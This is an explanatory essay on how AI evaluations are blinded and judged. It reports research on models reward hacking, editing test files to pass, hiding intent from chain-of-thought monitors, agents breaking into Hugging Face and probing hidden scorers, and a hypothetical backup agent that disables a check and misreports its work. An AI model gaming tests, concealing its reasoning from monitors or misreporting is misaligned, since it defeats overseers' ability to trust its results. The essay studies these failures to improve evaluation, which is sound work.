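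AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a score. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* specifies that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. For AVERI's part of the pilot, the division was therefore:

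| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Prompts and responses | No | Yes | No |
| Model's name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Findings | Confidential report | Yes | No |

The "no" in Google's column is a weaker guarantee than it looks. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed secret and outside the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. The code that runs a model has to read the prompts, so AVERI was relying on Google for part of the protection that the enclave should have provided.

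AVERI also relied on Google in other ways. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published source and get an identical copy, which would be the surest way to confirm what it does. Google's services also signed and verified the report that contained the fingerprint. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but a company determined to look would have faced less of an obstacle than "cryptographic guarantee" implies.

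The pilot tested whether two organisations could keep secrets from each other, not whether secrecy changes scores. No model had ever processed the AILuminate prompts, so Google could hardly have trained on them, even without an enclave. The enclave's main benefit is that AVERI can reuse the prompts on the next Gemini model with less worry that Google kept a copy. To measure how much this protection affects scores, an evaluator could send half of a prompt set through a developer's ordinary service and the other half through an enclave, then test the developer's next model on both halves.

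In an earlier and much more modest trial in 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute to test GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot used assets that both sides wanted to protect, but its model fitted on one chip. The next step, according to Trask and colleagues, is to support the largest models, which need many chips. They estimate that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, based on Nvidia's measurements of the chip rather than on the pilot. The two sides put more effort into legal agreements and reviewing each other's code than into the computing.

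In March 2026, NIST's AI centre agreed to study confidential evaluation with OpenMined. The work will inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### Was the pilot double-blind?

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" for this two-way secrecy, in which each side is blind to something. In medicine, however, the term normally means that neither the patients nor the people who treat and assess them know who received which treatment.

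The pilot hid the test from the developer but had no identity blinding. AVERI's graders knew they were reading answers from Gemini, so the judging was not blind by the medical definition. The graders did not have the model's parameters, but a judge can favour a company without them.

A buyer or minister who knows the phrase "double-blind" from drug trials could easily assume that a "double-blind" safety score came from impartial judges. "Mutually confidential" would describe the pilot better.

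An evaluator could add identity blinding fairly easily by running the same prompts on several models and giving the unlabelled responses to outside graders. An enclave doesn't prevent this. If the evaluator has only one model to test, it could mix in responses from a freely available model.

### When the model goes looking for the marks

A model may come across the answers or the scoring code while it works, even if the test was kept from its developer. When a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. NIST explains that the problem is familiar from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores, including cheating.

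Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested ways to catch models cheating on programming problems. They gave models problems in an environment where it was easy to cheat by writing the expected answers directly into the program or editing the files that tested it. To detect cheating, the researchers ran the program on hidden tests, asked an AI judge to read the work, and checked whether the test files had changed. They compared all three methods with human review.

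Hidden tests can catch programs that cheat on the visible ones, but Gabor and colleagues found that they improved detection only slightly and that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. For example, suppose a program has to say whether a number is prime, and the visible tests use 7, 9 and 11. A cheating program that says "yes" only to 7 and 11 passes them all but fails a hidden test that uses 13.

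One reason may be that a program can fail a hidden test either because it contains memorised answers or because of an ordinary mistake. For example, a program written in good faith that wrongly calls 1 a prime number could pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one. A judge who reads the code can tell the two apart. If that is the explanation, hidden tests are better for measuring the quality of the work than for detecting cheating, and an evaluator may want to do both. Detecting cheating is easier for a judge in programming, though, because the code contains the evidence, while an essay that repeats phrases the rubric rewards has no comparable evidence in its text.

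High scores are not a reliable sign of cheating either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, first inspected the suspiciously high scores on one set of research tasks and found cheating in three families of tasks. It then read every attempt at those tasks and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced suspicious scores. On another set, most tasks were scored pass or fail, so no score could stand out, and METR had a second model read the attempts instead. Both methods raised many false alarms.

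In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on longer tasks with more natural opportunities to cheat. A model can skip a checking step, guess the answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with a function that affects its evaluation. Some tasks form chains, so that researchers can study whether models cheat more when the work is longer.

The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company, whose Frontier Hazard Tracker publishes results for leading models. Gray Swan (2026) reported on 1 December that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%. News reports give figures for individual models:

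| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates appear in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article. The press release and the news reports list slightly different models, so the lowest rate may be 0.7% or 0.8% depending on the version.

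The test has only 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario, but the difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for that.

The figures don't measure how often a model cheats in everyday use, because the scenarios were designed to test for cheating. The ranking might also change as developers learn the test. A company could train its next model to behave well in these 25 scenarios without making it less likely to cheat elsewhere. Keeping the scenarios private would help with that, for the same reasons that private questions help in other tests.

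Hiding the scoring method can lead a model to try to find out how it works. In its August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, METR found agents trying to learn how a hidden scorer worked. According to MINT Research's summary of OpenAI's analysis, OpenAI found increasing rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that training had then reinforced the behaviour.

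### Does training teach models to please the marker?

When a developer uses a rubric in training, an automated grader serves as both judge and scorer, perhaps millions of times. A flaw in the grader that would distort one score in an evaluation can shape the model's general behaviour in training.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, looked for this effect in partly trained versions of o3 from a training run that aimed to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training. Apollo trained these versions further on invented documents, then put them in situations where pleasing the grader meant going against the developer's wishes. MINT Research reports that in one scenario, which involved breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader 40% of the time and a later one 87%.

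That is a large and worrying change, but it comes from one scenario. The documents may also have affected the two versions differently, since a more capable model might have understood them better. The result shows how a model behaves when it has information about the grader's preferences, but doesn't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from gaming.

A developer could measure that more directly by keeping some criteria out of training. Suppose experts write twenty criteria for each task. The grader uses ten in training, and the other ten stay hidden. Before training, the model meets half of each set. After training, the grader marks the model as meeting 80% of the training criteria and 58% of the hidden ones. Experts then check the answers against the training criteria and find that the model meets only 65%.

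| Criteria and judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training criteria, automated grader | 50% | 80% |
| Training criteria, human experts | 50% | 65% |
| Hidden criteria, human experts | 50% | 58% |

Half of the 30-point gain would then be false, because the grader accepted answers that experts rejected. The other 15 points would be real but uneven improvement, since the model gained only 8 points on qualities that the training ignored. A better grader would address the false verdicts, while training on more criteria, or on a changing selection of them, would spread the improvement more widely.

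The hidden criteria must cover different qualities from the training criteria, or the two sets will mostly overlap. If a training criterion requires a precedent and a hidden one requires a citation to a court case, the model will learn to meet both at once. The experts also shouldn't know which answers came from the trained model.

Preventing the problem is harder than measuring it. Anthropic screens training tasks for flaws before using them and monitors training. According to MINT Research, Anthropic has admitted that for Claude Mythos Preview this screening did not catch every problematic task in time, and that it has not measured how well the screening works.

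### Why a grader might not see the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to cheat often say so openly in this reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second AI model can read it and flag the misbehaviour.

When OpenAI tried penalising models for bad intentions in their reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. This happened because a model can avoid the penalty without behaving better. For example, if a model that has to repair a program is penalised for reasoning about disabling the failing tests, it can either repair the program honestly or disable the tests without mentioning the plan. When the honest repair is difficult, training may make the model more likely to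 disable the tests and leave the plan out of its reasoning.

OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought. The simplest way to do this is to show the grader only the finished work and have a separate monitor read the reasoning. The monitor can flag problems, but its findings don't affect the score. The model then has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent, and the reasoning stays useful as evidence.

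Hiding the chain of thought from the grader is an unusual use of blinding. It preserves the chain of thought as evidence by keeping the model from learning to write what the grader rewards, whereas hiding a model's name keeps the judge's own preferences from biasing the score.

A grader who sees only a model's answer will give full marks for a correct one, even if the model copied it from a file it should not have opened. This rewards the behaviour that the monitor is supposed to catch. A developer can reduce the problem by giving the grader a record of what the model did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, while still leaving out what it wrote to itself.

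The separation can also fail gradually. Developers who read the monitor's alarms naturally want to act on them. They might remove a task that provoked bad reasoning, or train the model on examples of better reasoning. Each correction is sensible, and the grader never sees a chain of thought (CoT). But Apollo argues that after enough corrections, the developer has done something "hard to distinguish from training directly against the CoT". The developer's choices, rather than the grader's scores, put pressure on the reasoning. Apollo wants outside reviewers to examine the whole history of those choices, because the finished model might show only reasoning that looks clean.

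## What do judges miss when context is withheld?

A grader who can't see a model's chain of thought will miss any admission of cheating in it. Most blinding has a similar drawback, and its size depends on what the judge would have learned from the hidden information.

Judges need some facts to assess the work at all. A judge can't tell whether medical advice is safe without knowing that the patient is pregnant, or whether an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps) issued a refund properly without seeing what it checked first. Hiding the developer's name and the consequences of the verdict shouldn't make the judge less accurate, because those facts have no bearing on whether an answer is correct and can only bias the judge.

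It is difficult to decide whether to withhold facts that both inform and bias the judge. A judge who sees a warning from an automatic monitor knows where to look but also expects to find what the monitor flagged. An agent's own account of its work can help the judge understand a strange step, but it can also lead the judge to excuse a bad one.

Two recent tests of agents withhold some of these mixed facts from the judge, as well as the purely biasing ones. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within limits set by the user. Its judge can search every step the agent took but isn't told which model the agent was or what an automatic check found. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the judge the request, the agent's actions and a description of the task's risks, but not the agent's hidden reasoning or the experimental condition.

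### Translations read one sentence at a time

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. The paper defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations, so a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach. Microsoft's raters scored sentences in random order without the surrounding text, so they couldn't penalise the machine for inconsistencies between sentences.

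Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether context mattered by hiring professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones. Each translator compared 55 whole articles and 120 single sentences, and chose the better version or declared a tie. Four translators saw the Chinese text and judged which version expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the two translations and judged which was better English. The researchers scrambled the words of one version in some pairs to catch careless raters.

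| Question | Text | Human version preferred | Machine version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 |

When the translators rated meaning, they slightly preferred the machine's translations of sentences, by a margin that could be due to chance, but clearly preferred the human translations of articles. The share of human wins, excluding ties, rose from 46% to 58%. Chance would produce a shift that large only about 1% of the time if every rating were independent, which is a generous assumption because a few translators rated the same articles and agreed poorly with each other (kappas between 0.13 and 0.32). When they rated the English, the human share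 rose from 62% to 69%, which could easily be due to chance.

Judges who see only single sentences can miss inconsistencies between them. In one article about a new phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", so a reader of the whole article might think there were three apps. An annotator using MQM, the error-marking scheme, would also need to see more than one of those sentences to notice the inconsistency.

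Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also disputed Microsoft's claim, but they didn't isolate the effect of context, because all their raters could see the neighbouring sentences. They tested two other explanations for Microsoft's result. One concerned the source text. About half of Microsoft's test sentences were originally in English, and a human had translated them into Chinese before the machine translated them back. Toral and colleagues suspected that these sentences were simpler. Five raters made 6,675 comparisons, which the researchers converted into ratings. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations rated 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20. On text originally in English, Microsoft's rated slightly higher, 1.06 against 0.77, though the difference could be due to chance.

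The raters' expertise also affected the scores. For texts originally written in Chinese, professional translators rated the human versions ahead by 2.25 to 1.20, while bilingual language-technology researchers rated them ahead by only 1.32 to 0.94.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's ratings of isolated sentences and found that the human translations scored significantly higher for text originally written in Chinese. Part of the parity claim therefore failed even without added context. Läubli and colleagues had used only articles originally written in Chinese, so the source language can't explain the difference they found between ratings of sentences and ratings of articles.

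These results come from an earlier period of machine translation. The 2018 system translated each sentence separately, while a current language model can read a whole article before translating it. WMT has also changed its evaluations, and since 2019 has shown raters at least some translations within their documents. But the problem can recur wherever judges see only extracts, because hiding context favours whichever competitor makes the mistakes that only context reveals.

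### Scans read with and without the patient's history

A radiologist who knows that a patient has a cough and a fever may look harder at the lungs or see pneumonia that isn't there. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests with and without clinical information. The information made readings more accurate overall, and no study found a significant loss of accuracy. The benefit was smaller in the ten studies that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible but invented information.

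Some of the improvement was in sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the reader identifies), without a loss of specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears). Specificity matters here because a reader can raise sensitivity just by calling more doubtful shadows tumours, which produces more false alarms, without getting better at telling a tumour from a harmless shadow.

Later research is less clear about which of these happens. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* lists three studies in which sensitivity rose from 38% to 84%, from 67% to 73% and from 38% to 52%, and specificity also rose in two of them. In a single-centre study, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three readers' accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87% when they had the patient's history. Yapp and colleagues' newer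 review of 22 studies, as reported by Radiology Business, found a benefit in most of them. However, more recent analyses that accounted for the location and number of abnormalities found higher sensitivity, lower specificity and no significant overall change, which looks more like a lower threshold for reporting an abnormality than better reading.

A reader who sees earlier evidence may also appear more accurate by repeating it. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) describes a study in which readers interpreted ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, with or without seeing the woman's mammogram. Ultrasound readings made with the mammogram scored 4.6% higher on a standard measure of how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones. But a doctor making a diagnosis would have the mammogram anyway, and showing it to the ultrasound reader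 made much less difference to the accuracy of the two tests combined.

An AI evaluator who shows the judge a monitor's warning can make the same mistake. The judge will probably agree with the monitor more often, and will seem more accurate if the monitor is usually right, without having found anything new. *ScopeBench* avoids this by combining the automatic check's result with the judge's verdict afterwards. If the check finds a violation, the run counts as one whatever the judge decides; otherwise the judge's verdict decides.

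### Agents judged by their final message

An agent that pays a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible can send the same final message as one that checked. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this a "corrupt success" and points out that scoring by outcome gives full marks to an agent that bypassed authorisation or invented a confirmation.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, earned a perfect score for the final state of the database and its final communication. The agent broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). These violations weren't necessarily dangerous. The most common one across all of Claude's runs was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which broke the system's rules but may not have affected the customer.

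Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, directly compared the two ways of judging on a simulated support desk. The desk's written procedure was to identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, pay the exact refund or pass the case on, and then reply. A script that always followed this procedure produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs by adding one of six types of mistake to each. Four of the types left the final reply unchanged.

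The same AI judge, a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, assessed the runs in two ways. In one, it received only the customer's request and the final reply. In the other, it received everything, along with instructions to check each step.

| | Request and reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged | 61% | 86% |
| Correct runs flagged | 33% | 0% |
| Mistakes that leave the reply unchanged: difference in flag rate from matching correct runs | 0 points | 100 points |
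| Invented promises in the reply: difference in flag rate from matching correct runs | 16 points | 18 points |

The judge that saw only replies flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with invisible mistakes, depending on the type of mistake. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often because the replies it read were identical. An evaluator who reported only the share of faulty runs flagged would therefore have credited the judge with finding mistakes it couldn't see.

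Even when the judge saw every step, it often failed to check the agent's reply. Some faulty runs followed the procedure correctly but ended with one of four invented sentences, for example a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of these sentences, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. When it missed one, it went through the steps, found nothing wrong with them, and passed the run.

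The judge's instructions mattered, as did what it could see. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the difference on invisible mistakes fell from 100 points to 69.

Artificial mistakes may be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi also let the same Qwen model run the support desk for 60 cases, and an automatic checker found failures in 13. The judge that saw every step flagged 6 of the 13, while the judge that saw only the replies flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the judge that saw every step flagged 4. Thirteen failures are too few to decide which judge was better, and the checker couldn't detect two of the six types of mistake. The seven failed runs that the judge missed despite seeing every step had all stopped after looking up the order and ended with a reply that sounded like a solution.

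In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations (44%) that a combination of fixed checks and AI judgement had found, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from technical errors. Ye and colleagues call this evaluation "trajectory-opaque", meaning that it doesn't examine the agent's steps, but the judge had the full transcript, including every tool the agent used, and even the grading program's source code. It lacked only the servers' own logs and a record of the system's final state. When Ye and colleagues added the server logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms.

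So the 44% measures how often a judge overlooked or excused violations it could see. With only 27 cases, the true rate could be between about 25% and 65%. The fixed checks did better because a program that looks for a forbidden action applies the same rule every time. An evaluator should use such checks wherever a rule is precise enough, and leave questions that need interpretation to the judge.

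Context also matters for honest refusals. If an agent's final message says that it could not complete a task, the judge needs the earlier steps to tell whether it stopped for a good reason or gave up. Epstein argues, but has not tested, that rubrics tuned to make judges agree tend to miss honest refusals, and adds that evaluations may drop refusals or score them as failures. In the support-desk test, the judge that saw only the replies wrongly flagged 10 of the 66 runs that had correctly passed a case on, and 23 of the 34 that had correctly paid a refund. It therefore wrongly flagged successes at a higher rate than refusals, though a different model or task could reverse this.

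### Showing the judge one thing at a time

When a fact could both inform and bias a judge, the evaluator can withhold it until the judge has recorded a verdict, then reveal it and have the judge record any change. Forensic scientists developed this approach after several embarrassing mistakes.

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official review found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's fingerprint can start to find its features in a blurred print from the scene. The suspect's print can therefore bias the examiner, who still needs it to make a comparison.

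The remedy is called linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the examiner works in this order:

1. Study the print from the crime scene alone and record its distinctive features.
2. Look at the suspect's print and compare the two.
3. Revise the original notes only within set limits, and document each change.

An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A detective, for example, would watch the security footage before reading the eyewitness statements.

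Some forensic scientists object that context makes their decisions more accurate, as it often does for radiologists. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes William Thompson's reply, in which he modelled how examiners decide. If irrelevant information, such as photographs of a murder victim, lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match, it can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Staging lets examiners use relevant context while keeping a record of what they thought before they saw it.

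In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) checked an AI judge by showing human graders information in stages. Their test, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from business-school cases. An AI turned each instructor's solution into a rubric, and an AI judge used it to grade the models' answers. Three people with experience of business-school grading first decided whether a question and its reference solution were usable, then wrote their own rubric and graded a model's answer. They saw the automated rubric and grade only after that, and then assessed them and compared them with their own.

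On ten answers that all three annotators had graded, the automated scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the human ones. After seeing the automated scores, the annotators rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the automated score or considered it equivalent to their own. These results measure different things, since people may accept a score that they would not have given themselves. If the annotators had not first graded the answers themselves, Patel and colleagues would have had only the more favorable result.

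The sample was very small, and the human rubrics weren't fully independent of the automated ones, because the annotators had read the reference solution that the automated rubrics came from before writing their own. If the instructor had overlooked a good answer, both sets of rubrics could have missed it. An evaluator could test for this by asking annotators to list what a good answer needs before they see any solution.

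### An agent's work in four stages

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a nightly backup. The agent may edit the backup program but may not use anyone else's password. An evaluator wants to know whether the agent stayed within those limits and reported its work honestly. A coordinator who does no judging holds all the material and releases it in stages.

| Stage | What the judge receives | What the judge records |
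|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, the limits, and a log of the agent's commands and their results | Using an administrator's password: violation. Switching off the check for damaged files: unclear |
| 2 | The agent's final message, which says that the backup works and every check passes | The message is misleading, because the agent had switched one check off |
| 3 | An explanation from the team that ran the agent, with an email in which the administrator lends it the password | Using the password: changed from violation to permitted |
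| 4 | The agent's chain of thought, which says that switching off the check will hide the damaged files | Switching off the check: changed from unclear to deliberate concealment |

The judge never learns the model's name or whether a release depends on the result. The log comes first because it is the most objective evidence. The final message has its own stage because a judge busy checking steps may forget to check it, as the support desk judge did. The team's explanation is useful but comes from people with an interest in the verdict. If the developer also trains on the verdicts, those from stage 4 should stay out of the score so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions.

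The evaluator can publish the judge's first and final verdicts side by side. This shows when the verdict changed, but not whether the change was right. The email was good evidence, but a plausible excuse could have changed the verdict in the same way. Over many runs, the evaluator can look for patterns, such as judges who accept one developer's explanations more readily than those of others.

Staging can also make an early mistake harder to correct. If the translation study had used it, the raters would have started by approving sentences that looked worse in the full article, and some people are reluctant to revise a verdict they have written down. Strict limits on changing verdicts would add to the problem. The first stage therefore has to include everything the judge needs for a fair first verdict, and the coordinator decides what that is. A coordinator who favours the developer could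 release the developer's explanation early, and one who dislikes the developer could leave out the email.

A long log also gives the judge more chances to recognise a model by its typical behaviour, so the context that makes judging more accurate may weaken identity blinding. Staging can't help if the judge overlooks a violation that the log shows, or if nobody recorded the step in which it happened.

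Some of these problems are easier to manage with an AI judge. A person can't forget what an earlier stage revealed, but an evaluator can start a fresh copy of an AI judge for each combination of facts, such as the log alone or the log with the explanation, and repeat each test to see how the verdicts differ. Comparing these verdicts with those of experts who have investigated the run thoroughly would show which facts make the judge more accurate and which only make it more lenient or severe.

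## Are separated scores more accurate than overall judgements?

A judge who has all the necessary facts may still weigh them badly, so combining the judge's separate scores with a fixed rule might be more accurate than an overall judgement. Some of the best evidence on this comes from hiring and university admissions, where researchers can check predictions against how people later performed.

### Choosing people by formula

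*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies that compared how well experts and formulas predicted applicants' performance. Both used material such as test scores, interview ratings and practice exercises. The experts formed an overall impression, alone or in a group, while the formulas treated every applicant the same way. The researchers avoided comparisons in which the formula had information the experts lacked, and in many studies the experts had more information than the formula.

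The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The 0.44 for job performance may be too high. Averaging the nine samples the paper lists for it, weighted by size, gives about 0.38, and the same calculation reproduces all five of the experts' figures. With 0.38, the formula would beat the experts by about a third, whereas Kuncel and colleagues report more than 50%. Kuncel and colleagues also tried a stricter correction for formulas that fit their original data too closely. It removed the formula's lead on two of the five outcomes but did not put the experts ahead on either.

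In five of the nine job performance samples, the formula gave every measure the same weight, and it still beat the experts in all five. The experts were occasionally more accurate. In one study of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later results, against 0.54 for the formula, but that sample is very small.

### Why a consistent rule can beat an expert

Experts lose accuracy by being inconsistent. An interviewer might rely mainly on test scores for one applicant and on charm for the next, without a good reason. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by finding the weights that best describe an expert's past ratings. A formula with those weights usually predicts better than the expert, which Kuncel and colleagues call one of the most striking findings in the field. The formula does better because it applies the expert's general approach consistently.

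Suppose a formula that imitates an expert has a correlation of 0.40 with job performance, and the expert's actual ratings have a correlation of 0.80 with the formula. If the expert's departures from the formula have nothing to do with performance, then:

expert's correlation with performance = 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32

The departures would help if they reflected real insight. They would need a correlation of only about 0.13 with performance to bring the expert back up to 0.40, but Kuncel and colleagues report that studies usually find little or no such insight.

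The result only partly applies to AI evaluation. An employer can fit the weights to years of results, while an AI evaluator usually has to ask experts what matters most. That may not be a serious problem, since equal weights did so well. A bigger difference is that a hiring formula uses detailed scores, while a rubric may reduce a long answer to a dozen yes-or-no verdicts. Evaluators also can't learn much from an average over typical applicants about rare disasters, which matter a lot in a safety test.

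An AI judge might also be more consistent than a person, which would leave a formula with less to correct.

### The same wargame move, judged twice

Epstein tested how consistent AI judges are, using a wargame in which a referee decides whether each player's action succeeds. The test used 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The players followed scripts, so a different ruling could not change what they did next.

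A player describes an action, gives arguments for and against it, and states its odds of success. The referee sets a target and a bonus or penalty, and the action succeeds if a roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the target. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only how the referee decided:

| Method | Who sets the target | Closest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
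| Rigid | The rulebook | A fixed scoring rule |
| Semi-Rigid | The rulebook, but an AI judge may adjust the ruling and must explain why | A rubric that the judge may adjust |
| Free | An AI judge | An overall judgement |
| Panel | Four AI judges, whose median counts | A jury |

The rulebook sets the target at (100 − stated odds in per cent) ÷ 5, plus 1, so a player who claims a 60% chance gets a target of 9. In one case, a roll of 10 plus the rulebook's bonus of 2 was enough for the action to succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

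Epstein then had two judges rule on all the actions again and counted how many outcomes changed:

| Judge | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Epstein acknowledges that a judge that starts from a fixed number should vary less than one that doesn't, so the interesting result is the size of the gap. It was 13.0 percentage points for Opus (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 16.4) and 7.4 for Gemini (3.4 to 11.6). Moving the target by one point changes the outcome of only about one roll in twenty, so the targets in Opus's free rulings must have moved by around three points on average.

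How much freedom a judge had mattered more than which model was judging. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

The panel disagreed with the rulebook on 40 actions, but the number of passes rose by only 8 because 24 actions changed from fail to pass and 16 from pass to fail. An evaluator who checks only whether a new judge gives the same average score could miss these disagreements.

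Such changes matter more when a conclusion rests on fewer rulings. One of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time a judge ruled again. Another was based on 190 rulings and changed in only one game, on one repeat.

The judges' responses did not show which rulings were unreliable. Panel members could say they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The panel's ruling was also no more likely to differ from the rulebook's when its members were badly divided.

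The study is a single preprint without peer review, and all nine games come from one exercise that Epstein's own organisation designed. The repeat runs came about six weeks after the originals, so updates to the models may have caused some of the changes. More importantly, the study measures stability, not correctness, because it had no right answers or human referees for comparison. The rulebook is perfectly stable, but it relies on the player's own claim. A player who claims a 95% chance gets a target of 2, so a real competitor could game it by exaggerating.

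Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on AI work graded with a rubric, and Epstein describes applying the wargame findings to AI evaluations as an argument, not a result. The study supports giving judges less freedom, but it doesn't test separated scoring, because no judge recorded separate verdicts for a program to add up.

### Exam answers with and without a rubric

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) is closer to an ordinary AI evaluation. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort then graded every answer three times.

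Lin also gave the judges an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The empty sheet scored zero all 432 times, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. This check would expose a judge that passes everything, but it can't show whether a judge can tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's own exam score from 79% to 93% but made almost no difference to the marks it gave as a judge. Larger, more expensive models also gave nearly the same marks.

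Lin then removed part of the judges' material for twelve of the questions. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judges.

| What the judges had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without either, the judges also scored answers higher, by about 7% of full marks. They could still tell apart the answers to a mathematics question, presumably because they could solve it themselves, but not the answers to questions they could check only with the official answer.

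The criteria made no measurable difference. The paper's title suggests otherwise because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. A judge given only the official answer is in effect making an overall judgement against a model solution, and this was as reliable as marking by criteria. The test used twelve questions, so it could have missed a small benefit, but it is the most direct evidence here against the idea that splitting a grade into criteria makes it more reliable.

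Many open-ended AI tests have no official answer, so criteria may matter more in those tests. Lin's study provides little evidence on this. Three of the twelve questions were essays without official answers, and the judges gave all the essays nearly the same marks whatever guidance they had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin had no human markers who could have settled the question.

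### How much of a score comes from the judge?

Lin also reports that the choice of answer explained 95.6% of the variation in scores and the choice of judge only 0.2%. These figures are easy to misread as showing that it hardly matters who judges.

Suppose two judges mark two models on two questions, out of 10:

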